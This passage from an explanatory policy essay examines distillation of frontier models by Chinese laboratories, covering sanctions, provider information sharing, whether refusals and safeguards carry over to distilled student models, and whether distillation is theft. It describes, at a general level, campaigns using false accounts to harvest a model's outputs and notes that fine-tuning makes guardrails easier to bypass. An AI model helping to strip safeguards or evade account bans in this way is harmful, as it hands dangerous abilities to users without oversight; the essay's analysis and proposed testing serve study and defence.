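Sanctions would be an awkward tool against distillation. The accused laboratories already lack permission to use Claude, so another prohibition would not by itself stop them from opening accounts under false names. Sanctions could raise the laboratories' costs by restricting what American companies sell them, but they could also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to limit this damage.

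Letting providers share information would interfere less with legitimate business. The joint advisory recommends it, but the companies worry that it could break antitrust law. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about false accounts and attack methods would probably be legal, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should confirm this, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Sokhansanj also supports this, despite being sceptical of most other measures.

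The providers' own defences may already have had more effect than any US government action. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. An anonymous person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Zhipu relied on distillation to some extent. But one source can't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

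### Do safeguards carry over?

Much of the security case depends on the claim that a distilled model can gain its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Just Security warns that such models could pass through China's AI industry to its military and intelligence services. The worry is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the models from these campaigns keep their teachers' safeguards. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, to study this.

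Anthropic runs classifiers that check requests to Fable, and it can close a customer's account. A student model can't acquire these safeguards by learning to predict Fable's answers, because they are outside Fable itself.

A student model can learn refusals, because they are text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than the models they started from. This is some evidence that good behaviour can transfer, although avoiding toxic language is much easier than recognising a request to help with a cyberattack.

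Coding sessions probably transfer less of this behaviour. An agent that refuses a task produces no patch to test and no edit for the user to accept, so both common filters discard its session. The student then trains only on examples of an agent doing what it was told. It might still refuse harmful requests because of its earlier training, but Henderson and Lemley note that customising a model makes its guardrails easier to bypass.

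One could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on a frontier model's sessions and the other on its own successful sessions, then giving both the same harmful requests. If both copies became equally compliant, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, not the frontier model. The test should also measure how well each copy could carry out the requests, since a compliant model is less dangerous if it can't carry them out.

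Henderson and Lemley point out that no reliable method prevents harmful modification of open-weight models. This is true whether or not a model learned from Claude, so for these models, losing refusals may matter less than gaining abilities. The security argument is therefore strongest if distillation gives the public a dangerous skill that no open-weight model had before. Anthropic's account of Zhipu targeting cybersecurity skills makes that plausible, but it doesn't show what Zhipu's models gained.

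### Theft or ordinary competition

People who call distillation theft emphasise who pays for the research. A company that spends billions on a model has an obvious complaint if a rival uses thousands of false accounts to copy part of it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls the practice freeriding. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, argues that distillation also lets Chinese companies get around chip controls by copying abilities they lack the chips to develop themselves.

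Critics reply that the American companies also built their models on other people's work. Henderson and Lemley observe that the companies trained on material scraped from others and now want to stop anyone from doing the same to them. Sokhansanj adds that the companies have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. Power over AI would become more concentrated if the companies could keep learning from other people's work while barring others from learning from theirs.

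This is a good argument against giving providers a new property right in their models' output, but a weaker defence of the Chinese campaigns, because a laboratory can learn from a rival without creating fake customer accounts. The American companies' own record on access is also flawed. Reddit accuses Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance, and Anthropic's settlement with the authors concerned pirated books.

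The two kinds of copying also affect the market differently. A distilled coding model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot trained on a novel usually doesn't replace the novel. This difference favours the providers, although it is less clear for a website such as Reddit, whose readers may take their questions to a chatbot instead.

Sokhansanj proposes punishing the use of false identities and the evasion of bans, without creating new property rights in the output. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful than let companies decide through their terms. Either approach would treat a university group that openly trains a student model on a few thousand sessions differently from a laboratory that hides its identity through a proxy service. Neither would fully satisfy the providers, since a company could still buy recordings from honest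 customers and train on them.

They would also do little about indirect copying. The White House alleges that Kimi K3 learned from Fable, which Moonshot disputes. Even if it did, an American start-up that trains on Kimi's answers has never accessed Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic's contract and computer-fraud claims against the start-up would be weak. Variant expects the frontier developers to seek limits on American use of Chinese models instead, on national security grounds.

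Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate deal with Moonshot once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. If model weights can't be copyrighted, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, Moonshot may also have trouble enforcing its terms.
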